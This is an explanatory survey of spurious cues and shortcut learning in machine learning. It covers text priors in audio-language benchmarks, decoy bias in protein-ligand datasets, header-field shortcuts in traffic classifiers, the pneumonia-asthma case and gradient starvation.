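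The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models kept 60% to 72% of their scores without sound, but this range includes correct guesses. A model that learned nothing from the question and guessed every answer would still keep 36% of the average MMAU score and 52% of the average MMAU-Pro score. The last row therefore subtracts chance from both scores:

$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{\text{accuracy without sound} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with sound} - \text{chance}}$$

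| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model alone | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Audio-language model without sound | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Audio-language model with sound | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Share of the score kept | 65.1% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Share kept above chance | 45% | 29% | 42% |

On all three benchmarks, more than half of the models' above-chance score required the recording. The correction also changes the order of the benchmarks. MMAU-Pro appeared to have the strongest text prior mainly because its scores with sound are lowest, so guessing accounts for a larger share of them.

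Models vary widely around these averages. On MMAU, DeSTA-2.5 kept 8% of its above-chance score without sound, while Audio Flamingo 3 kept 72%. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were built from the same text model and have almost the same accuracy with sound, 75.0% and 74.8%, but they score 60.9% and 48.7% without it. The ordinary benchmark score therefore doesn't measure how much a model gained from the audio. Since these two models share a text model and answered the same questions, the strength of the text prior also depends on how developers trained the model.

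Without sound, most of the audio-language models scored higher than the text models they were built from, and Foo and colleagues conclude that audio training strengthens the text prior. Training on many similar questions could teach a model which answers are common. But some text models may have scored lower because they did not always give an answer. The text model underlying DeSTA-2.5 scored 20.3% on MMAU-Pro, which is below chance.

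### How much of the recording is needed

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two, three, four or five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. They counted a question as needing audio if the model answered it correctly with the whole recording and incorrectly without it. On average, only 3.0% to 4.2% of these questions needed more than one piece to answer.

This figure greatly understates how much of a recording the models need, because a question counts as answerable from one piece if the model gets it right on any piece. A model guessing independently among four options would be right at least once 76% of the time over five pieces, and 98% of the time over the 14 pieces from all four ways of cutting. Real guesses on the same question are probably less independent, but luck could still account for many of the successes.

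The average accuracy on half a recording is better evidence, because it still counts a wrong answer on one half when the model guesses correctly on the other. On MMAU's music questions, accuracy was 65.9% with the whole recording, 64.6% with half and 47.1% with none. For speech, the figures were 67.2%, 57.5% and 39.5%. Half a recording gave 93% of the whole recording's gain in accuracy for music but only 65% for speech, where the missing half may contain the words that answer the question.

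Needing only a short piece of a recording is also different from using a shortcut. A second of barking is enough to identify a dog, and a model that relies on it is using the intended evidence. The result matters for benchmarks meant to test whether a model can follow a long recording.

### The case for MMAU-Pro

Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) claim that their benchmark, *MMAU-Pro*, "cannot be solved through language priors alone". Experts wrote its questions and wrong answers by hand to discourage answering by elimination. As evidence, Kumar and colleagues report that five text-only models, given the questions and options, scored 16.3% to 32.9%, compared with 27.9% to 41.3% on three earlier benchmarks. They calculate that random guessing would score 23.4% on MMAU-Pro.

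This does not contradict the 36.0% that Foo and colleagues found, because they tested audio-language models with the sound removed, and those models have had additional training. In both tests, models without sound were far from solving the benchmark, but 42% of the above-chance score is still a large share to get from text alone.

The text-only scores are also less reliable than they appear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 16.3% in Kumar and colleagues' study and 31.2% in Foo and colleagues' study, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 32.9% and 20.3%. The two studies scored answers differently and may not have used the same questions. But scores well below chance suggest that a model refused to answer or that the software misread its answers, so the lowest score, 16.3%, is poor evidence that the questions are hard to answer from text.

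Kumar and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random noise:

| Model | Noise | Real recording | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.2% | 51.7% | 84% |
| Phi4-MM | 34.9% | 38.7% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.3% | 46.1% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.6% | 52.2% | 25% |

They interpret the drops as evidence that the questions contain "minimal exploitable language cues". The results for the two Qwen models partly support this, but the other two models kept most of their above-chance scores. Foo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the benchmark's questions about everyday sounds, where average accuracy was 44.5% with the recording and 41.6% without it. The models may have been unable to detect the relevant sounds, but they still got most of their score from the text.

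Adding answer options reduces lucky guesses but doesn't necessarily make a question depend more on sound. On 177 questions, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4% with three options to 37.8% with ten, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 43.5% to 38.9%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the longer lists are much harder, but fewer lucky guesses can explain the entire fall. If each model answered some questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest, the share answered without guessing rose from 27% to 31% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 15% to 32% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

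Rewording the questions with GPT-4o had the opposite effect, raising Phi4-MM's score from 37.5% to 41.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's from 43.4% to 48.6%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gains to stronger language cues, but clearer questions could also help a model that uses the audio. Testing the models on the reworded questions without audio would have distinguished the two explanations.

Open-ended questions have no answer options, but models can still score well on them without sound. In the eight-model study, models averaged 66.0% on MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions with sound and 67.9% without it. A language model rates these answers on criteria that include clarity and relevance as well as correctness, so a fluent guess can get a high score.

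### When the text contradicts the sound

Like other cue-only tests, the no-audio test shows that a model can use a cue, but not that it relies on the cue when it also has the recording. A model might answer "a cow" to the moo question without a recording, yet answer "a child" when given a recording of a child imitating a cow. To test reliance, researchers have to make the text and the sound point to different answers.

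In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 3,000 examples, with questions about everyday sounds, emotion in speech, and vocal sounds other than speech. They gave the models each recording with no description, an accurate one, a false one or an irrelevant one. The instructions warned that the description might be inaccurate.

Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds with no description, 75.5% with an irrelevant one and 1.5% with a false one. It could evidently use the recordings, because it did well without a description, but it almost always followed the description when the two conflicted. Irrelevant descriptions lowered accuracy much less than false ones, so the extra words alone don't explain the drop to 1.5%.

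Qwen2-Audio also shows that a model can score near chance on a benchmark without audio and still follow the text when text and audio conflict. In the experiments by Foo and colleagues, it scored 26.0% on MMAR without sound, practically the same as guessing. The no-audio test therefore reveals little about how a model handles such conflicts.

Audio Flamingo 2 resisted false descriptions better on everyday sounds, where its score fell from 68.0% with no description to 35.3% with a false one. But on vocal sounds it fell from 30.0% to 1.3%, while another model, SALMONN-7B, fell only from 60.5% to 25.1%. Resistance depended on the task as well as the model. Telling models to prioritise the audio helped only a little, and fine-tuning them on examples with conflicting audio and text helped more but did not solve the problem.

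These tests are harsher than most benchmark questions because a false description directly contradicts the correct answer, whereas the word "moo" only makes one answer likely. A model trained to trust what users write may follow a false description even if it would not let ordinary wording override a clear sound. The failure still matters in practice because people often describe a recording when they ask about it, and their descriptions can be wrong. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) examines how this preference for text arises inside the models and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining them.

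### Questions about music

Researchers can also rewrite a benchmark so that its questions are harder to answer from the text alone. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this with MuChoMusic, a benchmark of four-option questions about music. They first gave the questions to 11 text-only models. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. OpenMU, an audio-language model built from Llama 3 8B, scored lower with the music than Llama 3 8B did without it.

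At first, the text-only models often refused to answer because they had no access to the music, so Zang and colleagues prompted them to guess. This supports the suspicion that refusals lowered some of the text-only scores on MMAU-Pro.

One question asks which instrument begins a piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune, a badly chosen option, because it isn't an instrument. It then correctly chose the guitar based on general knowledge that songs often start with one.

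Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong ones. They measured how strongly a text-only model favours the wrong answers with a "perceptual index":

$$\text{PI} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong answers} \mid \text{question})}{p_{\text{text}}(\text{all answers} \mid \text{question})}$$

One language model wrote many plausible wrong answers for each question. A second, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeatedly compared small groups of them with the correct answer, and the procedure kept the wrong answers that Qwen rated most likely. The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861. The accuracy of the text-only models fell to about chance, as did that of audio-language models when noise replaced the music.

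A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options would have an index of 0.75. Qwen's index is 0.861, meaning it gives the correct answer only 14% of its probability, so the new options often make the text cue point to a wrong answer rather than only removing it. A model that combines the music with what is plausible from the text will be at a disadvantage, even if it processes the audio well. The revised benchmark therefore partly tests how models handle conflicts between text and audio, though the contradictions are milder than those in the false descriptions.

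Models can still answer some questions in later benchmarks from the text alone. *Music I Care About* (2026) describes a system that generates questions from music recordings, images and sheet music. Removing the music or replacing it with noise clearly lowered models' performance, but it stayed above chance.

### A challenge that filters out text cues

DCASE, a series of public challenges on recognising sounds, made dependence on audio the subject of a task in 2026. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, describe how the organisers filtered four-option questions about music, speech and everyday sounds:

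1. Several audio-language models answered each question with silence in place of the recording. The organisers discarded the question if more than one model was right.
2. A language model measured how natural each option seemed, again with silence. They discarded the question if the correct option seemed most natural.
3. A text-only model tried to answer from general knowledge, and they discarded the questions it got right.
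4. People checked that the recording supported the correct answer and that the wrong ones were plausible but did not fit the sound.

The final test had 3,000 questions. Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, all built from open models. The systems scored between 31.87% and 58.33%, with a median of 50.87%. The winner combined two audio-language models. Its developers had chosen training questions partly by comparing the answers given with the recording to those given with silence.

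The filter can add a new cue to the benchmark, a side effect like that of the new MuChoMusic options. After the second step, the option that the language model rates as most natural is always wrong. Someone who knew this and had access to the same model could score 33% by excluding that option and guessing among the other three. There is no sign that any team did this.

The filter may also help explain why all 36 systems failed on the same 233 questions. The organisers attribute these failures to weaknesses shared by the underlying models. If the wording of these questions suggests a wrong answer, systems that rely on that wording would make the same mistake. Many of the systems also share a language model or come from the same family. The audio for some of the questions may also be hard to hear.

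The published results don't include scores for the entries with the sound removed, so they don't show directly how much each system used the recordings. The strongest indication comes from a separate development set that went through the same filter, on which Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 62.5% without additional training. It seems unlikely that a model could score this high from text alone, because several models had failed to answer these questions when silence replaced the recording.

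### Medical recordings and closed models

MedMosaic has 46,701 questions about coughs, heart and lung sounds, and medical conversations. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Its no-audio test is one of the few to include a closed model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose overall score fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 42.8% to 30.8%, and Audio Flamingo 3 from 24.1% to 21.0%. The loss for Audio Flamingo 3 is small, although Rajgarhia and colleagues call the drop substantial for all three models. The breakdown by question type is less reassuring than the overall scores.

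| Questions about | Gemini-2.5-Flash, with sound | Without | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with sound | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 73.6% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 11.4% |
| Shorter speech | 66.6% | 30.4% | 52.7% | 11.5% |
| Coughs | 52.8% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| Heart sounds | 47.2% | 51.2% | 33.8% | 42.5% |
| Lung sounds | 51.6% | 43.9% | 36.6% | 63.3% |

On questions about conversations, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was close to guessing without sound, while Gemini-2.5-Flash still got about a third right. A model that is better at using text can therefore answer some questions without sound that another model cannot. On heart sounds, both models did better without the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also did much better without it on lung sounds, scoring 63.3%, more than six times chance.

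Rajgarhia and colleagues don't explain these reversals. The same few answers may be correct for many of the recordings, so a model that cannot interpret a heart or lung sound might do better by choosing the most typical description. Gemini-3-Flash generated the questions and the reference answers, which may also have introduced text cues. Gemini-2.5-Flash may be more likely to choose similar wording, which would raise its score with or without sound. Two health professionals checked 145 of the questions and rejected only 4.8%, but they judged clinical accuracy, not whether someone could answer without listening.

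None of the studies described here reports a no-audio score for a closed model from late 2026. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) includes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but it tests whether models use tone of voice, not how well they answer without a recording. Newer closed models may well score higher without audio than the eight open models did, since Qwen3-30B, the strongest text model in the study that tested those eight, already reached 50.8% on MMAU without audio. A higher score on these benchmarks could then come from better use of the question's text as easily as from better use of the audio.

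## Spurious cues in molecules, network traffic and patient records

Like audio-language models, some drug discovery models take two inputs, a protein and a small molecule. They predict whether the molecule binds to the protein, but they can do just as well when given only the molecule.

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so chemists first use software to rank large collections of compounds, a step called virtual screening. Docking programs try each compound in many positions within the protein's binding site and score the fit with a formula based on physics. Developers hope neural networks can learn a better score from examples, and that it will also work for new proteins and compounds.

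### Compounds chosen not to bind

Training requires both compounds that bind, called actives, and compounds that don't. DUD-E, a widely used dataset, covers 102 proteins and has 22,886 actives and over a million decoys, which are compounds presumed not to bind. Its makers chose decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives, so that a model couldn't succeed by, say, always picking the heavier molecule. Because a compound with nearly the same structure as an active may also bind, they discarded the 75% of candidates most structurally similar to each active. This guaranteed that decoys would differ structurally from actives, which made structure a cue.

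Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained a network on three-dimensional grids showing each compound docked in its protein, then trained a second version with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. Both had an average AUC of 0.98. Like other cue-only tests, this shows only that a model could reach this score without the protein, so they also tested the networks trained with the protein on grids from which it had been removed. The average AUC was still 0.98, and the largest change for any protein was 0.027.

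These results have two other possible explanations, but two further experiments make them unlikely. Each network was trained for one protein, so the protein was the same in every example and could not help to separate actives from decoys. In principle, a network could also have learned the shape of the binding site from the positions of the docked compounds. But a simple method that copies the label of the most similar compounds, using only their two-dimensional structure, had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins. And when Chen and colleagues trained on ten proteins and tested on the other 92, the average AUC was 0.80 both with and without the protein.

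They distinguish two cues in the compounds. Decoy bias is any pattern that the selection rule left in the decoys. Analogue bias is the resemblance among compounds that bind to the same protein or to related ones. To separate the two, they built a second test set that used actives of other proteins as each protein's decoys. The table gives the average AUC of networks trained on the compounds alone, for test compounds from the same protein as the training compounds, from one with a similar function, and from one with a different function.

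| Decoys in the test | Same protein | Similar function | Different function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DUD-E decoys | 0.983 | 0.835 | 0.618 |
| Actives of other proteins | 0.927 | 0.682 | 0.500 |

The AUC of 0.500 is what a network without the protein or either cue should score. Decoy bias raises the AUC to 0.618 on average, and much higher in some cases. On the enzyme COMT, 11 networks, each trained on a different unrelated protein, all had an AUC above 0.9, and the one trained on HIV integrase reached 0.998.

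Analogue bias explains most of the 0.927. Whether it is spurious depends on what the network is used for. Compounds similar to a known binder often bind too, so a network that relies on this resemblance can help chemists find more such compounds, but it can't help with a protein that has no known binders.

The network trained on ten proteins fell to about chance on the second test set, even when its input included the protein. Ten proteins may be too few to learn how binding works, and Chen and colleagues had made the test harder by picking decoys that a docking program ranked highly. They also tested two networks that other researchers had trained on PDBbind, a collection of measured binding strengths, so these networks had not learned from DUD-E's decoys. Their average AUCs on DUD-E were 0.709 and 0.632, compared with 0.725 for the docking program AutoDock Vina.

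### What later datasets changed

One response was to make decoys whose physical properties match those of the actives more closely. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a network that generates such decoys. Their average structural similarity to the actives was 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 for the original DUD-E decoys. This low similarity keeps the risk of accidental binders low, but it means the decoys still differ structurally from the actives. A network that generates molecules may also leave its own pattern in them, as speech synthesisers do in audio.

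Another response was to avoid decoys. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* describes a dataset of 1,162 inhibitors of the protein PDE10A, all from one Roche project that measured their binding strength consistently. A model has to predict how strongly each one binds, so it can't score well by recognising decoys. Some test sets contain only compounds from later years, which makes it harder to rely on similar compounds in the training set. But the data cover only one protein, so good results would not show that a model can work on a new protein.

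Testing models that receive only the compound or only the protein is the easiest safeguard, and it works with any dataset. The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* relays the advice to run this test. If either model does as well as the full model, the full model's score is not evidence that it has learned how the compound and protein fit together.

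### Counters that identify a connection

Data travels over the internet in packets. Each packet has headers, with fields such as the sender's and receiver's addresses, followed by the content, which is now usually encrypted. Network operators still want to know which application or attack a packet belongs to, so researchers train classifiers on recorded traffic. To get labelled data, they visit one website or run one program at a time and give every packet in the recording the same label. Anything that stayed constant during the recording can then predict the label.

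The packets exchanged in one connection form a flow. Under TCP, the protocol that most websites have traditionally used, each side starts a counter at a random number and raises it as it sends data. Every packet contains its sender's counter and an acknowledgement of the other side's. These two numbers have about $2^{64}$ possible combinations, so packets with similar values almost certainly come from the same flow. If researchers split packets at random into training and test sets, a classifier can match a test packet to its flow and copy the label, much as a medical model can recognise a patient it was trained on.

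*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ET-BERT, a model pretrained on network traffic the way language models are pretrained on text. The task was to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet came from.

| Preparation of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| The same trained model, with counters and timestamps randomised in the test | 19.5% |
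| Counters and timestamps randomised in training and test | 52.2% |
| Split by flow | 28.0% |

The second row is direct evidence that the model depended on those fields, because only they changed. The accuracy in that row doesn't measure what the model could have learned without them, since a random counter can also point to the wrong flow. Retraining raised the accuracy to 52.2%, well above the result for the split by flow, so other fields probably also helped to identify flows. The comparison with the last row is less exact because Zhao and colleagues balanced the training classes for the split by flow, but apparently not for the random split.

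Pretraining contributed almost nothing to the original score. A version of ET-BERT that started from random weights reached 97.1% with the random split.

A single encrypted packet reveals little about which website it belongs to, but the sizes, directions and timing of a sequence of packets can reveal more. When classifiers received several packets from each flow, netFound reached 90.8% even with the data split by flow. The correction therefore doesn't show that encrypted traffic can't be classified.

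### Is an address a shortcut?

Zhao and colleagues also built their own model, Pcap-Encoder, which they trained to extract information from headers. With the encoder frozen and the data split by flow, it identified the website of a single packet with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for TrafficFormer, the best of the five existing models. They call Pcap-Encoder the only model with a useful representation of traffic.

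But Pcap-Encoder received the addresses, while TrafficFormer's standard preparation randomises them. Without addresses, Pcap-Encoder's F1 fell from 63.7% to 13.0%, below TrafficFormer's 24.0%. On a second task, recognising 16 applications, it fell from 71.0% to 52.5%, compared with 54.4% for TrafficFormer. Most of Pcap-Encoder's advantage therefore seems to come from the addresses. A simpler method, a random forest using header fields chosen by experts, also dropped without addresses, from 78.0% to 39.4% on the websites.

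A model can reasonably identify a website by its address while the site stays there, but not by the address of the computer that recorded the traffic. Zhao and colleagues leave developers to choose between a model that uses the addresses of one network and a model that has to work on other networks.

The website's name can also appear in an unencrypted field at the start of a connection. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes this field for every method before comparing them. One of its datasets is UNSW's *CipherSpectrum*, which has 1,000 visits to each of 40 websites for each of three encryption methods. Because every website has the same number of visits, a classifier can't gain anything by favouring the most common one.

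### Small trees that imitate large classifiers

Splitting by flow removes cues that identify a single connection, but not those shared by a whole class. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) looked for such cues in published classifiers. Their method, Trustee, trains a decision tree to give the same answers as the classifier, then keeps only the branches that cover the most data. An expert can then check whether the resulting rules make sense. The table gives F1 scores for three of the classifiers.

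| Task | Original data | Change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | 0.955 | First 128 bytes altered | 0.398 |
| Detecting the Heartbleed attack | 1.000 | New attacks that close each connection | 0.000 |
| Telling attacks from normal traffic | 0.999 | Traffic from a university campus | 0.282 |

A VPN sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The VPN classifier was a neural network that received the first 784 bytes of each recording, and a decision tree with three rules reproduced all its answers. The first rule checked whether byte 49 was at most 17. Most VPN recordings lack an Ethernet header, so their byte 49 is the protocol number, which is 6 or 17. All the other recordings have the header, which makes byte 49 part of a hardware address. The network was detecting a difference in file format, as was the synthetic-speech detector trained on data with MP3 compression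 in only one class.

However, the tree did not show everything the network depended on. The network's F1 stayed at 0.955 when Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes in the tree's rules, but fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63 and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes. The data contained many equivalent cues, so a tree could match the network's answers on the original data while using different ones.

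Heartbleed tricks a vulnerable server into sending back part of its memory. In the original recordings, the attacker kept the connection open between requests. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the server's reply, and the classifier missed all of them. The first rule in the tree uses the size of the reply, which is real evidence of the attack. That size had hardly changed in the new attacks, so the classifier must also have depended on the unusually long connections. Its perfect F1 score came from a test set with as few as three Heartbleed examples.

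The third classifier used every bit of the packet headers. Its tree relied on the "time to live", a number that each router lowers by one. Linux starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. The dataset's makers had launched the attacks from outside the network and produced the normal traffic inside it, so this number revealed where a packet came from. Jacobs and colleagues removed this and other prominent fields and retrained the classifier, but it still had an F1 of 0.990 from the TCP options alone.

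The drop to 0.282 on campus traffic may partly reflect domain shift or wrong labels, since the labels came from another detection system that can make mistakes. But one clear cause is that the classifier recognised port scans by their missing second packet. Most scans in the training data had a single packet, while most on the campus network had two. Jacobs and colleagues caution that they could only examine classifiers with public code and data, so their findings may not represent the field.

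### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one method learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The method learned this rule because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

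Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds up separate contributions:

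$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $f_j$ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and $f_{ij}$ is the contribution of a pair of features. The model used only ten pairs, so a doctor could look at a graph of every term. It was at least as accurate as a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

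Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea was recorded as 0, which the dataset used when the level was normal or had not been measured. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, so the model was using the doctors' impression of the patient.

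The explanation for the asthma result came from the doctors on the project. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they said the rule was probably a true pattern. Their explanation is plausible but untested in these data, because none of the 46 features records intensive care.

### Whether the asthma link is spurious

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under current care and 25% would die at home, compared with 11% and 13% of other patients. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts that patients with asthma are less likely to die. A hospital that sent its lowest-risk patients home would therefore send patients with asthma home first, and five times as many of them would die. Testing the model on held-out records could not reveal this danger, because those patients also received the usual care.

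*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the treatment policy a confounding factor and the low predicted risk an error. But intensive care is a mediator rather than a confounder, because it lies on the path from asthma to survival and doesn't cause asthma.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example of real confounding. A New Zealand model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease for a woman who takes blood pressure medication and 8% for an otherwise identical woman who doesn't. The likely reason is that past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, leads to both the prescription and the disease. The difference doesn't mean that the first woman should stop taking the medication.

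*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes the asthma case better. The model correctly estimated a patient's chance of survival with usual hospital care, but the project's goal was to estimate the chance of survival at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. Caruana (2022) likewise considers the unedited model good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

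The link comes from how hospitals treat patients, not from how researchers collected the records, so it is not spurious in the way the clinic's hum is. It should hold in any hospital that treats asthma the same way, but it becomes misleading when someone uses the prediction to change the treatment that produced the link. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a successful model can invalidate its own predictions in this way, and that newer models can have the same problem. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for some patients in its data starting statins later, so a patient may appear to be at low risk because similar patients got treatment.

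Editing the model is only a partial solution. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a tool that removes the asthma term, so the model predicts an average risk for patients with asthma. Their risk at home is probably well above average, but records of treated patients can't show by how much. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment being considered, which requires randomised trials or methods that estimate treatment effects from ordinary records.

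### Cues with and without a name

Asthma was easy to find because it had its own column. Many of the cues described here do not.

| Data | Cue | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Asthma | In a named column |
| Patient records | Test not ordered | In a named column, if one knows what 0 stands for |
| Network traffic | Counters, addresses, time to live | In named header fields |
| Network traffic | Missing Ethernet header | In the position of every later byte |
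| Molecules | Selection of decoys | Across the whole structure |
| Sound | Length of the opening silence | In the waveform, but easy to measure |
| Sound | Room and microphone | Across the whole recording |

Researchers can change a cue more precisely if it is stored in a named field. Zhao and colleagues could randomise a counter without touching the encrypted content, and a hospital can change the asthma entry from yes to no. A room's acoustics can't be removed from a recording as cleanly, because noise reduction also alters the speech. The length of a silence is an intermediate case, because it becomes an ordinary column of data once someone thinks to measure it.

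Decoy bias is more like room noise than like asthma in patient records, because no single atom marks a compound as a decoy. Chen and colleagues could still expose the problem because the protein is a separate input that they could remove, just as the recording can be removed when testing an audio-language model. A Parkinson's detector can't be tested this way because it receives the voice and the room noise as one signal.

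A named feature can still be a spurious cue that nobody notices. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a rule that exaggerated a known danger might have seemed reasonable. People also need to be able to read the model to find such a rule. The neural networks of the 1990s had probably learned the same asthma rule, but the researchers discovered it only because they trained a simpler model on the same data.

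## Why models learn these cues, and which remedies address which cause

The cues in the previous sections vary widely, but four causes account for most of them. First, researchers gather examples in a way that ties the label to a source. Second, training favours cues that are easy to learn. Third, pretrained encoders pass on information about rooms and speakers. Fourth, many groups reuse the same small collections, which lets a cue go unnoticed for years. Each cause has its own remedies, some of which have much better evidence than others.

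### Labels tied to a source

This cause has the strongest evidence, because researchers have created such links on purpose. Shim and colleagues compressed only one class of speech, Bolaños and colleagues paired birds with wind, and in both cases the models came to depend on the link. In real collections such as the Pitt corpus, researchers have measured the link between noise and diagnosis but can usually only infer how it arose, because they cannot repeat the recording sessions.

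The direct remedy is to balance the collection by recording every label at every source. If the clinic and the university in the Parkinson's example had each recorded as many patients as volunteers, the hum would predict the label no better than chance. This only works for sources that someone thought to balance. It also works best for links created by the sampling, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes from links that exist in the world. For example, Parkinson's patients are older than average, so a collection balanced on age no longer resembles the people a doctor will see.

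More data with the same bias doesn't help, as the ASVspoof 5 training set showed. Adding a few exceptions may not help much either. Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise major and minor keys from sine-wave melodies alone, and it labelled every square-wave melody as minor. Adding two square-wave melodies to a training set of 40,000 changed the network's scores noticeably, but accuracy approached its normal level only when square waves made up a considerable share of the data. The experiment concerns domain shift, since timbre was unrelated to key, but a handful of recordings from a second clinic could likewise be too few.

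*Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) proposes exploiting this cause deliberately, by adding spurious cues to published data so that other people can't train useful models on it. It notes that removing shortcuts is hard even for someone who knows the dataset precisely.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Labels give the correct answer but don't specify which evidence a model should use to reach it. When several cues fit the labels, networks tend to learn the simplest one, which is called simplicity bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models also favour the spurious cue when it is less noisy than the intended one, as the hum is less noisy than the tremor.

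The way classifiers learn from their errors can make this worse. Suppose the Parkinson's detector gives each recording a score $f(x)$, positive for "patient" and negative for "volunteer", and the true label $y$ is 1 or −1. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the detector's confidence. Classifiers of this kind usually train on the logistic loss, and the size of its slope is how hard one example pulls on the model:

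$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the pull is 0.5. Once an easy cue raises an example's margin to 3, the pull falls to about 0.05, so the example contributes about a tenth as much to learning anything else.

A margin of 3 is about where a hum-only model would settle, since the odds that the hum is right are 19 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. The tremor is right in 80% of recordings and wrong in 20%, which partly cancel, so the average pull towards using it starts at 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30. After the model has learned the hum, the average pull is

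$$0.6 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95) = 0.057$$

The pull is now less than a fifth of what it was, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of recordings in which the hum misleads. A very large network may memorise those recordings, which would remove that half too. If the hum were perfectly linked to the diagnosis, there would be no such recordings, and the pull would keep shrinking as the margin grew.

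*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its analysis, a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the other. In a small example with two classes of points in a plane, shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made a network use one dimension and ignore the other. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

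The melody experiment provides the best evidence from audio that a network can prefer an easier cue to a more reliable one. When timbre predicted every label, the network learned nothing about keys, but both cues fitted the training data equally well. The results with weaker links between timbre and key are more informative. Lin and colleagues varied the share of training melodies with the biased pairing in eleven steps, and accuracy on melodies where timbre was unrelated to key began to fall behind at about 70%. If the other 30% had no link, timbre was right for about 85% of the training melodies, while key was right for all of them by construction. The network therefore relied less on the more reliable cue and more on one that was presumably easier to learn. The experiment demonstrates this preference, but gradient starvation as its mechanism is an inference, because the experiment measured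 accuracy and scores rather than gradients.

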